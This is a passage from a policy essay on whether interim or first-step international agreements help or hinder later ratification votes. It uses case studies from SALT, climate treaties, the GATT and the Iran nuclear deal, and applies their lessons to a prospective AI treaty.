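Support fell every time, by between 8 and 19 percentage points, although three of the seven differences (second, third and last rows) were not statistically significant at the usual level. A nudge about retirement savings had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so the small measure had to address the same problem to reduce support, and people weren't simply reluctant to back two policies at once. The order also mattered, because people who decided on the tax first were just as willing to support the nudge afterwards.

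The public policy graduates are the group most relevant to ratification. More than half of the graduates in that experiment had held jobs in which they influenced policy, yet they responded like everyone else. They even rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, when the tax is far more effective.

In the last experiment, telling people that the nudge would reduce emissions only slightly prevented the effect. Support for the tax was 72 percent instead of 60, and the nudge remained as popular as before. Telling people that the tax revenue could reduce other taxes worked equally well. A government that opens an AI incident channel could likewise say plainly that the channel does not limit anyone's training runs.

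Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, found it among owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of the 1,846 respondents first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste, and this reduced their support for climate policy in farming (Landcare Research, *Crowding out*). By contrast, *Moderating spillover* reports that thinking about one's own green behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy. It found a reduction only where the policy seemed to put its costs on individuals instead of industry. If that is right, the effect may be weaker for a cap on AI training, whose direct costs would fall on a handful of companies.

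### From carbon taxes to treaties

Crowding out could be weaker or stronger with treaties than with a carbon tax. Participants in these experiments chose between policies within minutes and never saw the small one in operation. Years pass between two treaties, and in that time the first can fail publicly, or its inspectors can find something alarming. Either event could increase demand for a second.

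A first treaty can also show senators that the other government keeps its word, but the experiments leave out this benefit. Like the Paris pledge experiments, they measure public opinion rather than senators' votes.

But the experiments probably understate the effect of activists who stop campaigning. A survey counts a person who mildly favors a test ban the same as one who would march for it. The test-ban movement lost its marchers, and a survey that asked only whether people favored a ban might have missed the change.

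Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. This advice is risky for a treaty, because announcing the second step can lose the votes of senators who want only the first. Kennedy took this risk with the 1963 test ban and still won 80 Senate votes, but he had also promised the Joint Chiefs that underground testing would continue.

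## Conditions legislators place on the next agreement, tested on SALT and climate

Kennedy won support for the 1963 test ban with promises about what the United States would continue to do. Senators can also ask for promises about the next treaty. When a government presents an agreement as a first step, legislators know to expect a second and can state their terms for it before it is negotiated. If the first agreement needs their approval, they can attach those terms to it while the president still wants their votes.

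A condition of this kind may reveal to negotiators what the legislature would have refused anyway, which keeps them from signing a treaty that can't pass. Or it may lead legislators to refuse a treaty they would otherwise have accepted, which narrows the win-set.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States and China are negotiating limits on very large data centers, and the United States will keep 100. China insists on at least 105. The pivotal senators would accept up to 110 for China but haven't said so. Without knowing this, American negotiators might sign a treaty that allows China 115 and lose the Senate vote. If the senators announce their real limit, negotiators can seek a deal between 105 and 110 that can pass.

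Suppose the Senate passes a resolution demanding equal numbers. Senators who voted for it would be embarrassed to support 105 for China, so a treaty that could have passed would now fail. But if China would have settled for 95, the resolution helps, because the American negotiators can truthfully say that the Senate won't let them go above 100.

Such resolutions need only a simple majority and usually have no legal force, so their effect depends on whether senators stick to them years later. A senator who votes no may have been opposed all along. The most useful evidence of whether a condition affected votes is what senators said before they set it and whether they supported a treaty that met it.

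### An unequal freeze

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The State Department (1972) described the freeze as "limited in scope and time" and recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate. The Interim Agreement went to both houses of Congress, and this satisfied the Arms Control and Disarmament Act.

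The two countries froze their forces at different levels, and SALT II, the treaty that followed, replaced these with equal totals.

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, 1972 (maximum) | 710 | 950 |
| All long-range launchers and bombers, SALT II (1979) | 2,250 | 2,250 |

Each side had to retire older missiles to reach the submarine maximum, so the combined totals for 1972 were about 1,710 American launchers and 2,360 Soviet ones. The freeze did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States led in both and had more than twice as many warheads overall, so the administration thought the deal was safe.

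Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, objected to making an unequal freeze the starting point for a permanent treaty, though it might be tolerable for five years. A press account reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes him as saying that "you cannot freeze technology" and that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty. The Soviet Union would eventually learn to put several warheads on each missile and would then have more missiles to put them on.

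### The Jackson amendment

The House approved the freeze in August by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*. In the Senate, Jackson offered an amendment urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The administration had shown no sign of accepting his argument while the Foreign Relations Committee was considering the agreements, but it did accept it after he dropped a harsher proposal that threatened to cancel the freeze if the Soviet Union took certain steps.

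The Senate adopted the amendment on September 14 by 56 to 35, then approved the freeze by 88 to 2. The joint resolution (U.S. Congress, 1972) also endorsed part of a declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow, which recognized each side's security interests on "the principle of equality." Neither the declaration nor the amendment specified how to measure equality. When Nixon signed the resolution, he called the agreement the beginning of a process.

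The amendment had no legal force, but 56 votes was a serious warning. Even if all 44 other senators had supported an unequal treaty, a president would still have needed 23 of the 56 to change their minds. Jackson's timing was also good. The SALT II talks opened in November 1972, two months after the vote, so American negotiators knew the condition from the start.

The condition worked against a trade that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief adviser on the talks, was willing to make, in which the Soviet Union would have kept more launchers and the United States more missiles with multiple warheads. Instead, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 that each side could have 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, would have lowered the total to 2,250 by the end of 1981.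 At the time of signing, the Soviet Union had 2,504 and the United States 2,283, so the Soviet Union would have had to cut far more.

This looks like the case in which a demand for equality gets better terms, though Jackson was not solely responsible. The Defense Department also wanted equal totals, and the ABM Treaty had already set the same limits for both countries. The two governments might have completed Kissinger's trade sooner, although the 56 votes for equality suggest that it would have struggled in the Senate.

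### Why SALT II never reached a vote

Jackson opposed SALT II even though it contained the equal totals he had asked for, and he compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler. He and other critics objected that the Soviet Union could keep 308 very large missiles of a kind the United States did not have, and that the totals left out the Soviet Backfire bomber, which might be able to reach American territory. They also doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet missile tests after losing its listening posts in Iran.

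Ronald Reagan likewise considered the treaty an "unequal bargain." The Congressional Research Service (CRS 1982) reports that he rejected it as president but agreed not to undercut its terms as long as the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The two sides could be equal in launchers and unequal in the total weight their missiles could carry, so meeting the condition did not settle the argument about equality. A Senate that demanded equality with China in an AI treaty would have the same problem, because the two countries could have equal numbers of data centers while one had far better chips.

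The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked Senate Majority Leader Robert Byrd to delay the floor debate on the treaty. The White House (1980) said Carter still thought ratification was in the national interest, but the invasion had made it inappropriate to consider the treaty at that time. Most of the arms control specialists quoted in *Delay on SALT* (Southerland, 1980) doubted that the Senate would approve it that year, if ever.

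The treaty was already in trouble before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Foreign Relations Committee had recommended it in November by only 9 votes to 6. The State Department's documentary history of the talks describes a letter from 19 senators expressing serious concerns. Carter replied on December 17, a week before the invasion. His reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter 1979), suggests that the senators had raised the treaty's terms, the changing military balance and the wider relationship with Moscow.

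Edward Rowny, a general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, estimated that the treaty had about 55 votes. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, he said the treaty had been "dead in the water for several months" when the invasion came. Rowny had left the delegation to campaign against SALT II, so he had a motive to remember it as doomed, and senators at the time disagreed about whether it was. But even if his count was several votes too low, Carter still had a lot of persuading to do.

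The 1972 condition explains little of that shortfall. SALT II met its literal terms, and negotiators had settled the equal totals by 1974. They spent much of the next five years on cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber. Détente, the easing of Cold War tension that had produced the first agreements, broke down in those years. Soviet support for wars in Angola and Ethiopia angered many Americans, as did the news in 1979 of a Soviet brigade in Cuba. The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* describes the many letters and petitions Byrd's constituents sent against the treaty. Distrust of the Soviet Union and doubts about the military balance probably account for most of the missing votes, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan probably accounts for the decision to stop seeking ratification.

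Senators have continued to set conditions for later arms treaties. When they approved New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty, in 2010, they required the president to seek talks with Russia on shorter-range nuclear weapons within a year of the treaty taking effect. The condition gave American negotiators clear guidance, but Russia was not interested and had no reason to follow it, and no treaty followed. CRS's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* reports that many members of Congress questioned any cuts below New START levels and did not want the president to agree to them without Congress.

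### What senators approved in 1992

The climate negotiators copied the ozone treaties' design and began with a framework convention. It aimed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate and required countries to report their emissions, but it did not set binding limits on those emissions. President George H. W. Bush had insisted on leaving limits out. He sent the convention to the Senate on September 8, 1992, and the Senate approved it a month later.

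Senators supported the same text for opposite reasons in the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992). Claiborne Pell, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called it "only a first step" and wanted negotiations on a protocol with targets to begin at once. Al Gore, Joe Biden and Max Baucus also wanted to build on it. The Republicans Trent Lott, Larry Craig and Alan Simpson supported it because it contained no targets. Simpson read statements from the negotiations into the record so that nobody could later claim the text contained targets.

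Mitch McConnell, a Republican from the coal state of Kentucky, had worried that a future administration might interpret the convention as a binding commitment to cut emissions. He raised this with Pell, who assured him publicly that any amendment or interpretation to that effect would have to come back to the Senate. The committee included this assurance in its report on the convention. McConnell said he was pleased to support the convention "with the chairman's assurances."

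Pell promised a separate vote on any binding targets, which gave senators who opposed targets less reason to reject the convention as a step towards them. His assurance probably made an already easy vote easier. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) gives the result as 92-0, but the Congressional Record shows a division, in which senators stand to be counted, and gives no total. The assurance satisfied both sides for the moment, because Pell's side got a foundation for a protocol and McConnell's side could still block a protocol with 34 votes.

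### From Berlin to Kyoto

The convention listed the industrialized countries in an annex and expected them to act first, under a principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities." In Berlin in 1995, its members decided that the existing commitments were inadequate and agreed to negotiate limits for the industrialized countries. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, also ruled out new commitments for developing countries in that round, and the Clinton administration accepted it.

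Robert Byrd, who represented another coal state, West Virginia, introduced a resolution against this approach on June 12, 1997, with the Nebraska Republican Chuck Hagel. The cosponsors in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) include liberal Democrats such as Barbara Mikulski and Carl Levin as well as conservatives such as Jesse Helms. The resolution's first condition was that the United States should not sign a climate agreement limiting industrialized countries' emissions unless it also required new commitments from developing countries, on a schedule, in the same period. The second was that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. According to the summary in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, any agreement sent to the Senate should also come with an analysis of its costs and of the laws needed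 to carry it out.

The Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution on July 25, 1997, by 95 votes to 0. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Hagel said the resolution was meant "to change the course of negotiations." He encouraged colleagues to put their statements in the record so that American negotiators would have them before a meeting in Bonn the following week. He also argued that the country lost credibility when it negotiated a treaty with no hope of ratification.

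The Senate had given negotiators unusually clear guidance, but they still didn't produce a treaty it could accept. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 would have required the United States to cut emissions to an average of 7 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012, but it set no limits for developing countries. Clinton signed it in 1998 but said he would not submit it to the Senate until important developing countries participated meaningfully, and he never submitted it. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing the Senate's 95-0 vote as proof of a consensus against it.

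Senators who want to influence a second agreement have to state their terms before governments decide what the talks will cover. Jackson stated his before the SALT II talks began. On climate, the Foreign Relations Committee said in 1992 who would have to approve future targets, but not what the targets should look like. The Senate did not state its terms for Kyoto until more than two years after Berlin. By then, over a hundred developing countries had a promise that the talks would not impose new commitments on them, and the United States would have had five months to persuade them to give it up.

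### Whether the Senate would have refused Kyoto anyway

The climate convention seems to have done harm here, because its annex became the line between countries with emissions limits and countries without them. But senators had objected to that division before the convention took effect. In 1992, McConnell argued that nobody had shown developing countries would accept binding cuts, and he called a one-sided American commitment "a tragic mistake." Craig quoted Gore's own warning that global emissions would rise by 250 percent by 2030 if industrialized countries halved theirs and developing countries did nothing.

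The economic objections did not depend on the convention either. In 1993 the Democratic-controlled Senate refused to accept a broad energy tax that the House had passed. By 1997 Republicans held 55 seats, and Hagel could cite opposition from the main federation of labor unions, the Farm Bureau and the National Association of Manufacturers. He also quoted a draft report for the Energy Department on six heavy industries, including steel and cement, which found that limits would mostly move production, jobs and emissions to countries outside the agreement. Unions and manufacturers would have made the same argument against any treaty that exempted China and Mexico, even without an earlier convention.

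There is little reason to think a comprehensive treaty would have done better. Bush refused to accept targets in 1992, and developing countries were no more willing to accept limits then than they were five years later. So the objection is mostly right. Even without the convention, Clinton would almost certainly have faced more than 34 opponents in the Senate if he had negotiated the same terms.

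The convention may have changed the size and staying power of the opposition. The vote was unanimous partly because of how Byrd and Hagel worded the resolution. Some supporters of a climate treaty, including John Kerry, read it as requiring developing countries to accept some commitment, but not the same cuts. They could vote for it to strengthen the American position in the talks, and they risked little because it was not binding. The 95-0 vote therefore doesn't show that 95 senators would have rejected Kyoto. But any senator who later voted for a treaty that exempted China would have had to explain the change. The resolution did narrow the win-set where the few senators who might have supported such a treaty were concerned, though not by enough to decide the outcome.

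This suggests a way to tell harmless conditions from harmful ones in AI negotiations. If senators who already oppose a one-sided cap on training demand that China accept one too, negotiators learn something they need to know. But undecided senators who commit to the demand before they know what China might offer could later feel obliged to reject a treaty they would otherwise have liked.

### Paris and the consent of 1992

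The 1992 vote eventually helped the Paris Agreement of 2015, though not by winning votes for it. The agreement partly met Byrd and Hagel's first condition, because poor countries set targets under it as well as rich ones. It requires countries to submit targets and report on their progress, but does not legally require them to meet the targets. On the last day of the talks, American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about industrialized countries' targets, because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent.

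President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that both he and President Biden cited the 1992 UN climate convention to justify joining this way. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, quoted by Carbon Brief, argues that Paris needed no vote because it "elaborates an existing treaty." Obama also relied on existing domestic law and his own constitutional powers. Some members of Congress disagreed, and a House resolution (Legilist, *HCONRES 97*) urged him to submit the agreement to the Senate, but it was not adopted.

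The assurance McConnell obtained in 1992 required Senate approval for any binding targets, so even in 2015 the convention could support an executive agreement only if its targets were not binding. Senators approving a first AI treaty would probably insist on a similar assurance about a training cap, even if they let the president join later agreements on lesser matters, such as how to report training runs.

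A president can unilaterally leave an agreement that a predecessor joined unilaterally. President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) set the withdrawal date as January 27, 2026.

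He then moved to withdraw the United States from the framework convention itself. The administration announced the decision on January 7, 2026, and gave formal notice on February 27. The withdrawal takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). The United States is the first country to leave. It had already stopped taking part, and Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, report that it sent no delegation to the November 2026 climate summit in Turkey.

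It is legally unclear whether a president can withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty without the Senate's approval (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026, *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*). The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979. Sue Biniaz, a former State Department lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that presidents can do so in practice and according to the mainstream legal view.

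Returning may be harder, because only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. The law professor Jean Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, so a future president could rejoin the convention without another vote and then rejoin Paris. Biniaz finds this persuasive, and Oona Hathaway of Yale thinks the case is very strong. Michael Gerrard of Columbia notes that no court has tested it. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, believes the Senate would have to vote again and that there is therefore "no way back now" for the United States.

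Hathaway points out that presidents have had the United States rejoin the International Labour Organization and UNESCO without asking Congress again. But Congress had authorized membership in both by joint resolution, which needs only simple majorities, so neither example shows that the Senate's consent to a treaty survives a withdrawal.

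## Interim deals made without a ratification vote, tested on trade and Iran

A president who wants limits on AI could make an interim deal now on his own authority, the way Obama joined the Paris Agreement, and seek approval for a binding treaty later. Such a deal can start within weeks. It also lets inspectors find out whether the other government complies, so legislators can judge that record when they vote on a treaty.

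Leaving legislators out of an interim deal creates the main risks. Legislators can use the interim period to organize against the final agreement. If the interim deal works tolerably well, governments may never replace it. The next president can also end it without anyone's approval.

Presidents have made several deals in this way and expected a fuller agreement to follow.

| First deal | In effect from | Intended next step | What happened |
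|---|---|---|---|
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) | 1948 | A permanent trade organization | Congress never approved the organization, and the GATT lasted until 1995 |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea | 1994 | Dismantling of North Korea's plutonium program | The deal collapsed in 2002 |
| Joint Plan of Action with Iran | 2014 | A long-term nuclear deal | Governments reached one in 2015, and the United States left it in 2018 |
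| "Phase One" trade deal with China | 2020 | A second phase on subsidies and other structural disputes | No second phase followed |

### The GATT and the Havana Charter

Truman could join the GATT without a new vote because Congress had given up much of its control over tariffs in the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934. The act let the president cut any tariff by up to half in exchange for cuts abroad. Congress first granted this power for three years, then repeatedly renewed it for fixed terms.

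In 1947, 23 countries met in Geneva to negotiate tariff cuts and draft a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO). They finished the tariff cuts first. To protect the cuts until the charter took effect, they turned the charter's chapter on trade policy into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and applied it provisionally, as the U.S. Department of State explains. Governments had to follow many of the rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so their legislatures did not need to change those laws. Truman proclaimed the agreement in December 1947, and it took effect on January 1, 1948.

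Fifty-three countries signed the charter in Havana that March. Besides tariffs, it had rules on employment, economic development, cartels, foreign investment and agreements to stabilize raw material prices. Truman praised it for dealing comprehensively with problems that earlier agreements had handled "piecemeal, if at all" (Truman Library, 1948). In April 1949 he asked Congress to authorize American membership (Truman, 1949), which needed only a simple majority in each chamber.

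The charter's breadth gave it several kinds of opponents. Toye, in *The International Trade Organization*, describes an alliance between protectionists, who feared a "superstate" that would override American sovereignty, and businesses that favored freer trade but thought the charter allowed too many exceptions. The National Association of Manufacturers belonged to the second group. Developing countries had won more freedom to use import quotas, and the investment rules, which American companies had asked for, were so weak that they might have reduced existing protections. Some labor unions also opposed the charter.

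The administration also had an argument that might have persuaded Congress, but it couldn't use it publicly. In May 1948 Clair Wilcox, one of the American negotiators, privately told advisers that the charter was "very one-sided" in the United States' favor, because it restricted practices that other governments used and the United States didn't. Other countries also had to ratify the charter, and they would not have done so if Washington had boasted of getting the better deal.

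The Korean War began in June 1950 and took up Congress's time. In December the administration announced that it would no longer pursue the charter. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States, and Britain gave up two months later. *Trade Charter Discarded* (1951), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said that without the Americans the organization could have "no real meaning."

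### Whether the GATT replaced the charter or survived it

The GATT made the charter easier to abandon, because American exporters already had their tariff cuts and Congress could ignore the charter without losing them. The administration also had to protect the president's tariff powers, which were due to expire in 1951. The U.S. Department of State's *Concern of the Department of State regarding the renewal by the Congress*, a group of official papers from November and December 1950, treats the renewal of those powers and the decision on the charter together. When the administration gave up the charter, it said it would instead ask Congress for legislation to make American participation in the GATT more effective.

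But the GATT probably lost the charter few votes. In the data-center example, the first agreement did harm because the pivotal senators would have accepted a cap to get inspections. The GATT would have done the same harm only if some members of Congress had been willing to accept the charter to get tariff cuts. They didn't need to, because the 1934 act already let the president negotiate cuts with one country at a time. The critics objected mainly over quotas, investment and sovereignty, and would have done so without the GATT.

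Toye also attributes the failure to weaker support in the State Department. Will Clayton, the charter's strongest advocate there, left the government after Havana, and Dean Acheson, who became secretary of state in 1949, supported it with less conviction. Toye doubts that better publicity would have changed the result. So the charter failed mostly for reasons other than the GATT. The GATT survived, and having it gave the administration less reason to fight for the charter.

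In 1955 governments drew up a smaller proposal, for an Organization for Trade Cooperation that would have done little more than administer the GATT. President Eisenhower asked Congress to approve it, but Congress never did, even though the GATT had by then worked for seven years. Congress did not end American participation in the GATT either. In 1951, when it renewed the president's tariff powers, it had added a clause saying that the renewal implied neither approval nor disapproval of the agreement.

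The provisional arrangement lasted 47 years, until the World Trade Organization absorbed its rules in 1995. The delay had drawbacks. The charter would have let governments take disputes to the International Court of Justice for a binding ruling, whereas a government that lost a dispute under the GATT could easily ignore the result. Toye thinks the ITO might also have attracted more poor countries, though he calls this speculative. These drawbacks count against the GATT only if the charter could otherwise have passed, and the evidence suggests it couldn't.

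### Iran's interim deal

Iran reached an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on November 24, 2013. Iran agreed to halt the most worrying parts of its nuclear program in return for limited sanctions relief. The deal took effect in January 2014 for six months. The governments extended it twice and then let it continue while they finished a long-term agreement.

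The most urgent concern was uranium that Iran had enriched to almost 20 percent. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent and weapons use about 90 percent, but most of the work needed to reach 90 percent is done by the time uranium reaches 20 percent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checked Iran's promises one by one and published the results roughly every month. *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), the twentieth of these IAEA reports, confirmed that Iran had not enriched uranium above 5 percent at any declared site since January 2014. Iran had diluted about 108 kilograms of the uranium gas enriched to almost 20 percent and put another 100 kilograms into a process that turned it into oxide, which is less convenient to enrich further. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz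 and Fordow every day.

The State Department's annual compliance review, excerpted in Iran Watch's *2015 Report on Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control* (2015), found that Iran had fulfilled its commitments under the interim deal. Supporters of acting before a ratification vote hope for this kind of record. But opponents could cite the review's other findings that Iran was still violating its older obligations to inspectors and had not answered their questions about past weapons research.

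Iran's compliance with the interim deal was clear on most points, but there was a technical dispute over one of them. Iran had to convert some of its growing stock of uranium enriched to less than 5 percent into oxide, and American officials were satisfied that it had. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *IAEA Report Shows Iran Not Yet Compliant with Interim Nuclear Pact* objected that inspectors had reported only how much gas Iran had fed into the conversion process. This mattered because, according to the IAEA's October figures, Iran had put in 4,334 kilograms of gas containing about 2,900 kilograms of uranium, and roughly half of that uranium had come out as uranium dioxide.

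### How Congress obtained a vote

Congress didn't vote on the interim deal, but its members used the long negotiations to prepare for the final one. The Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, reports that in January 2015 the Senate Banking Committee voted 18 to 4 for a bill that would impose new sanctions if the talks failed. A month later Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced a bill to give Congress a vote on any deal. The majority leader, Mitch McConnell, tried to bring it to the floor immediately after the Israeli prime minister addressed Congress, but McConnell backed down when the bill's Democratic sponsors objected to the timing. In March, 47 Republican senators told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke a deal that Congress had not approved.

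On April 2, 2015, negotiators in Lausanne announced a framework for the final agreement. Iran would reduce its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and would not enrich above 3.67 percent for at least 15 years. The framework showed that a deal was close and gave supporters concrete limits to defend, but critics had three months to attack the terms before the text was final. They seized on differences in how the American and Iranian governments described the timing of sanctions relief.

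Twelve days after the announcement, the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously approved Corker's bill, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. Corker later recalled that the White House had threatened a veto until about 90 minutes before the committee vote, when officials saw that they would lose badly. His account is in the Congressional Record's *Hire More Heroes Act of 2015* (2015), named after an unrelated bill that senators used for the Iran debate. The Senate passed Corker's bill 98 to 1 on May 7. The only opponent, Tom Cotton, had organized the letter to Iran and wanted the deal submitted as a treaty.

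The act gave Congress real power, though much less than a treaty vote would have. Existing sanctions laws let the president waive sanctions on national security grounds. Corker said that Obama had intended to rely on these waivers for eight and a half years before asking Congress to lift the sanctions permanently. The act suspended the waiver power for 60 days so that Congress could review the deal. Congress could approve the deal, disapprove it or do nothing, and only disapproval would stop the president from waiving the sanctions.

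Under the review act, the president could veto a resolution of disapproval, so opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers to block the deal. Thirty-four senators, enough to defeat a treaty, could therefore save the deal by upholding a veto. According to a speech in the Congressional Record (2015), the act's drafters had also planned for a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, so 41 senators could keep a disapproval resolution from reaching the president.

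Governments concluded the final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on July 14. On September 10 the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two votes short of the 60 it needed. *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal* (Davenport, 2015) reports that all 54 Republicans and four Democrats voted to end debate. Two later attempts to end debate also failed. The House rejected a resolution to approve the deal by 269 to 162, with 25 Democrats voting against it. The House also resolved by 245 to 186 that Obama had not complied with the review act, according to Ballotpedia's *Iran nuclear agreement*.

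### What the interim phase gave each side

If only the 42 senators who protected the deal supported it, it would have fallen 25 votes short as a treaty. Corker blamed the route Obama had chosen. He argued that a president who needed the Senate's approval would have sought its support during the negotiations, and that a deal ending Iran's nuclear program would have passed almost unanimously. But Iran had refused to give up enrichment through a decade of sanctions, so the terms Corker thought could pass the Senate were probably outside Iran's win-set.

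The interim phase gave supporters 20 months to finish the negotiations and show that Iran would accept limits and daily inspections. Iran's record during that time won over no Republican senators. It may have helped keep wavering Democrats in support, although party loyalty to Obama could also explain their votes.

In a speech, Senator John Hoeven, a Republican from North Dakota, raised objections to the final deal that even perfect compliance with the interim one would not have answered. He expected Iran to receive more than $100 billion from frozen accounts, some of which it might give to armed groups abroad. Embargoes on conventional arms and ballistic missiles would end after five and eight years, respectively, and restrictions on the nuclear program would begin to expire a few years later. He also thought Iran would have less reason to comply once it had the money, because the United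 States would have given up much of its leverage. As in the models of starting small, good behavior when little was at stake couldn't settle doubts about what Iran would do later.

Opponents of the Iran deal gained the review act, a public vote in which majorities of both chambers opposed the deal, and a campaign issue. John McCain promised that they would use "every tool at our disposal" against the deal. They could not block it in 2015, but on May 8, 2018, President Trump withdrew from it and began to restore sanctions. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began exceeding those limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021.

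Corker warned in 2015 that an executive deal could not outlast the president who made it unless his successor agreed. But ratification would not have legally prevented withdrawal, as President George W. Bush showed when he left the ABM Treaty thirty years after the Senate approved it. The stronger argument for a treaty vote is political, because a Republican president who wanted to leave would have had to repudiate a deal that many senators of his own party had endorsed. Ratification would have taken 67 votes, and with only 46 Democrats and allied independents in the Senate, at least 21 would have had to come from Republicans.

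### North Korea and Phase One

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 shows that legislators can weaken a deal even without a vote on it. North Korea froze its plutonium program at Yongbyon. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two power reactors, less suited to making weapons material, that an international consortium would build. President Clinton did not submit the deal to the Senate. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress, which had to approve the American money for the oil every year. Congress attached conditions to the money, and deliveries often arrived late.

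Inspectors nevertheless confirmed that the freeze held for eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret program to enrich uranium, a different route to a bomb that the inspectors at Yongbyon were not assigned to monitor. The Bush administration and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. The secret program and the response to it did more to end the deal than the funding disputes. Still, any interim AI agreement that depends on annual funding for inspectors or monitoring equipment would give Congress the same opportunity to dispute that funding.

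The Phase One trade deal, which Trump signed with China in January 2020, needed no vote because he could reduce tariffs that he had imposed under existing law. Fortune (2020) described it as a first step in a longer negotiation on structural disputes. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. It bought none of that extra, according to the economist Chad Bown in WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*. Total exports of the covered goods and services reached $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of what China had committed to buy.

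The pandemic was partly to blame, but Bown also considered the target unrealistic. The schedule made failure more likely because it required additional purchases to be more than 60 percent higher in 2021 than in 2020. China was already far behind in June 2020 and never caught up. Bown viewed the deal's wider effects more favorably. In The Diplomat's *Chad Bown* (2022), he predicted that history would credit it with "a fairly important role" in trade relations during those two years.

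Phase One outlasted the first Trump administration, which signed it. President Biden neither canceled it nor negotiated a second phase, and most of the tariffs stayed. In October 2025 the second Trump administration opened an investigation into whether China had carried out the agreement (USTR 2025). Its filing, quoted by Supply Chain Dive, also alleged failures on intellectual property and forced technology transfer. A deal can therefore remain in place for years while one side does much less than it promised. Because no second phase ever reached Congress, we can't tell from this case how such a record would have affected a vote.

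### Obtaining an agreement and making it last

A larger study supports Corker's view that Senate approval makes agreements last. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* applied methods that medical researchers use to study patients' survival to 7,966 American agreements reported between 1982 and 2012. Treaties stayed in force significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he controlled for other factors that might affect how long they lasted. Nyarko attributes this to the political capital needed to win the Senate's approval. A president who uses that capital signals a serious commitment, so other governments have more reason to trust it.

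Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that the study treats an agreement's disappearance from the official list as a failure, although governments design many agreements to expire. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on food exports, changing the products and quantities each time. Each agreement ended, but the cooperation continued. In 76 agreements involving the United States from a random international sample, Koremenos also found that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed duration and to deal with uncertain conditions.

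Her objection is good because a difference in intended length could produce much of Nyarko's result. Presidents also tend to seek Senate approval for agreements that already have broad support, and these might last longer under any procedure. The study also leaves out political commitments such as the Iran deal. Treaties may well be harder to abandon, but we can't tell from Nyarko's figures how much longer the Iran deal would have lasted if the Senate had approved it.

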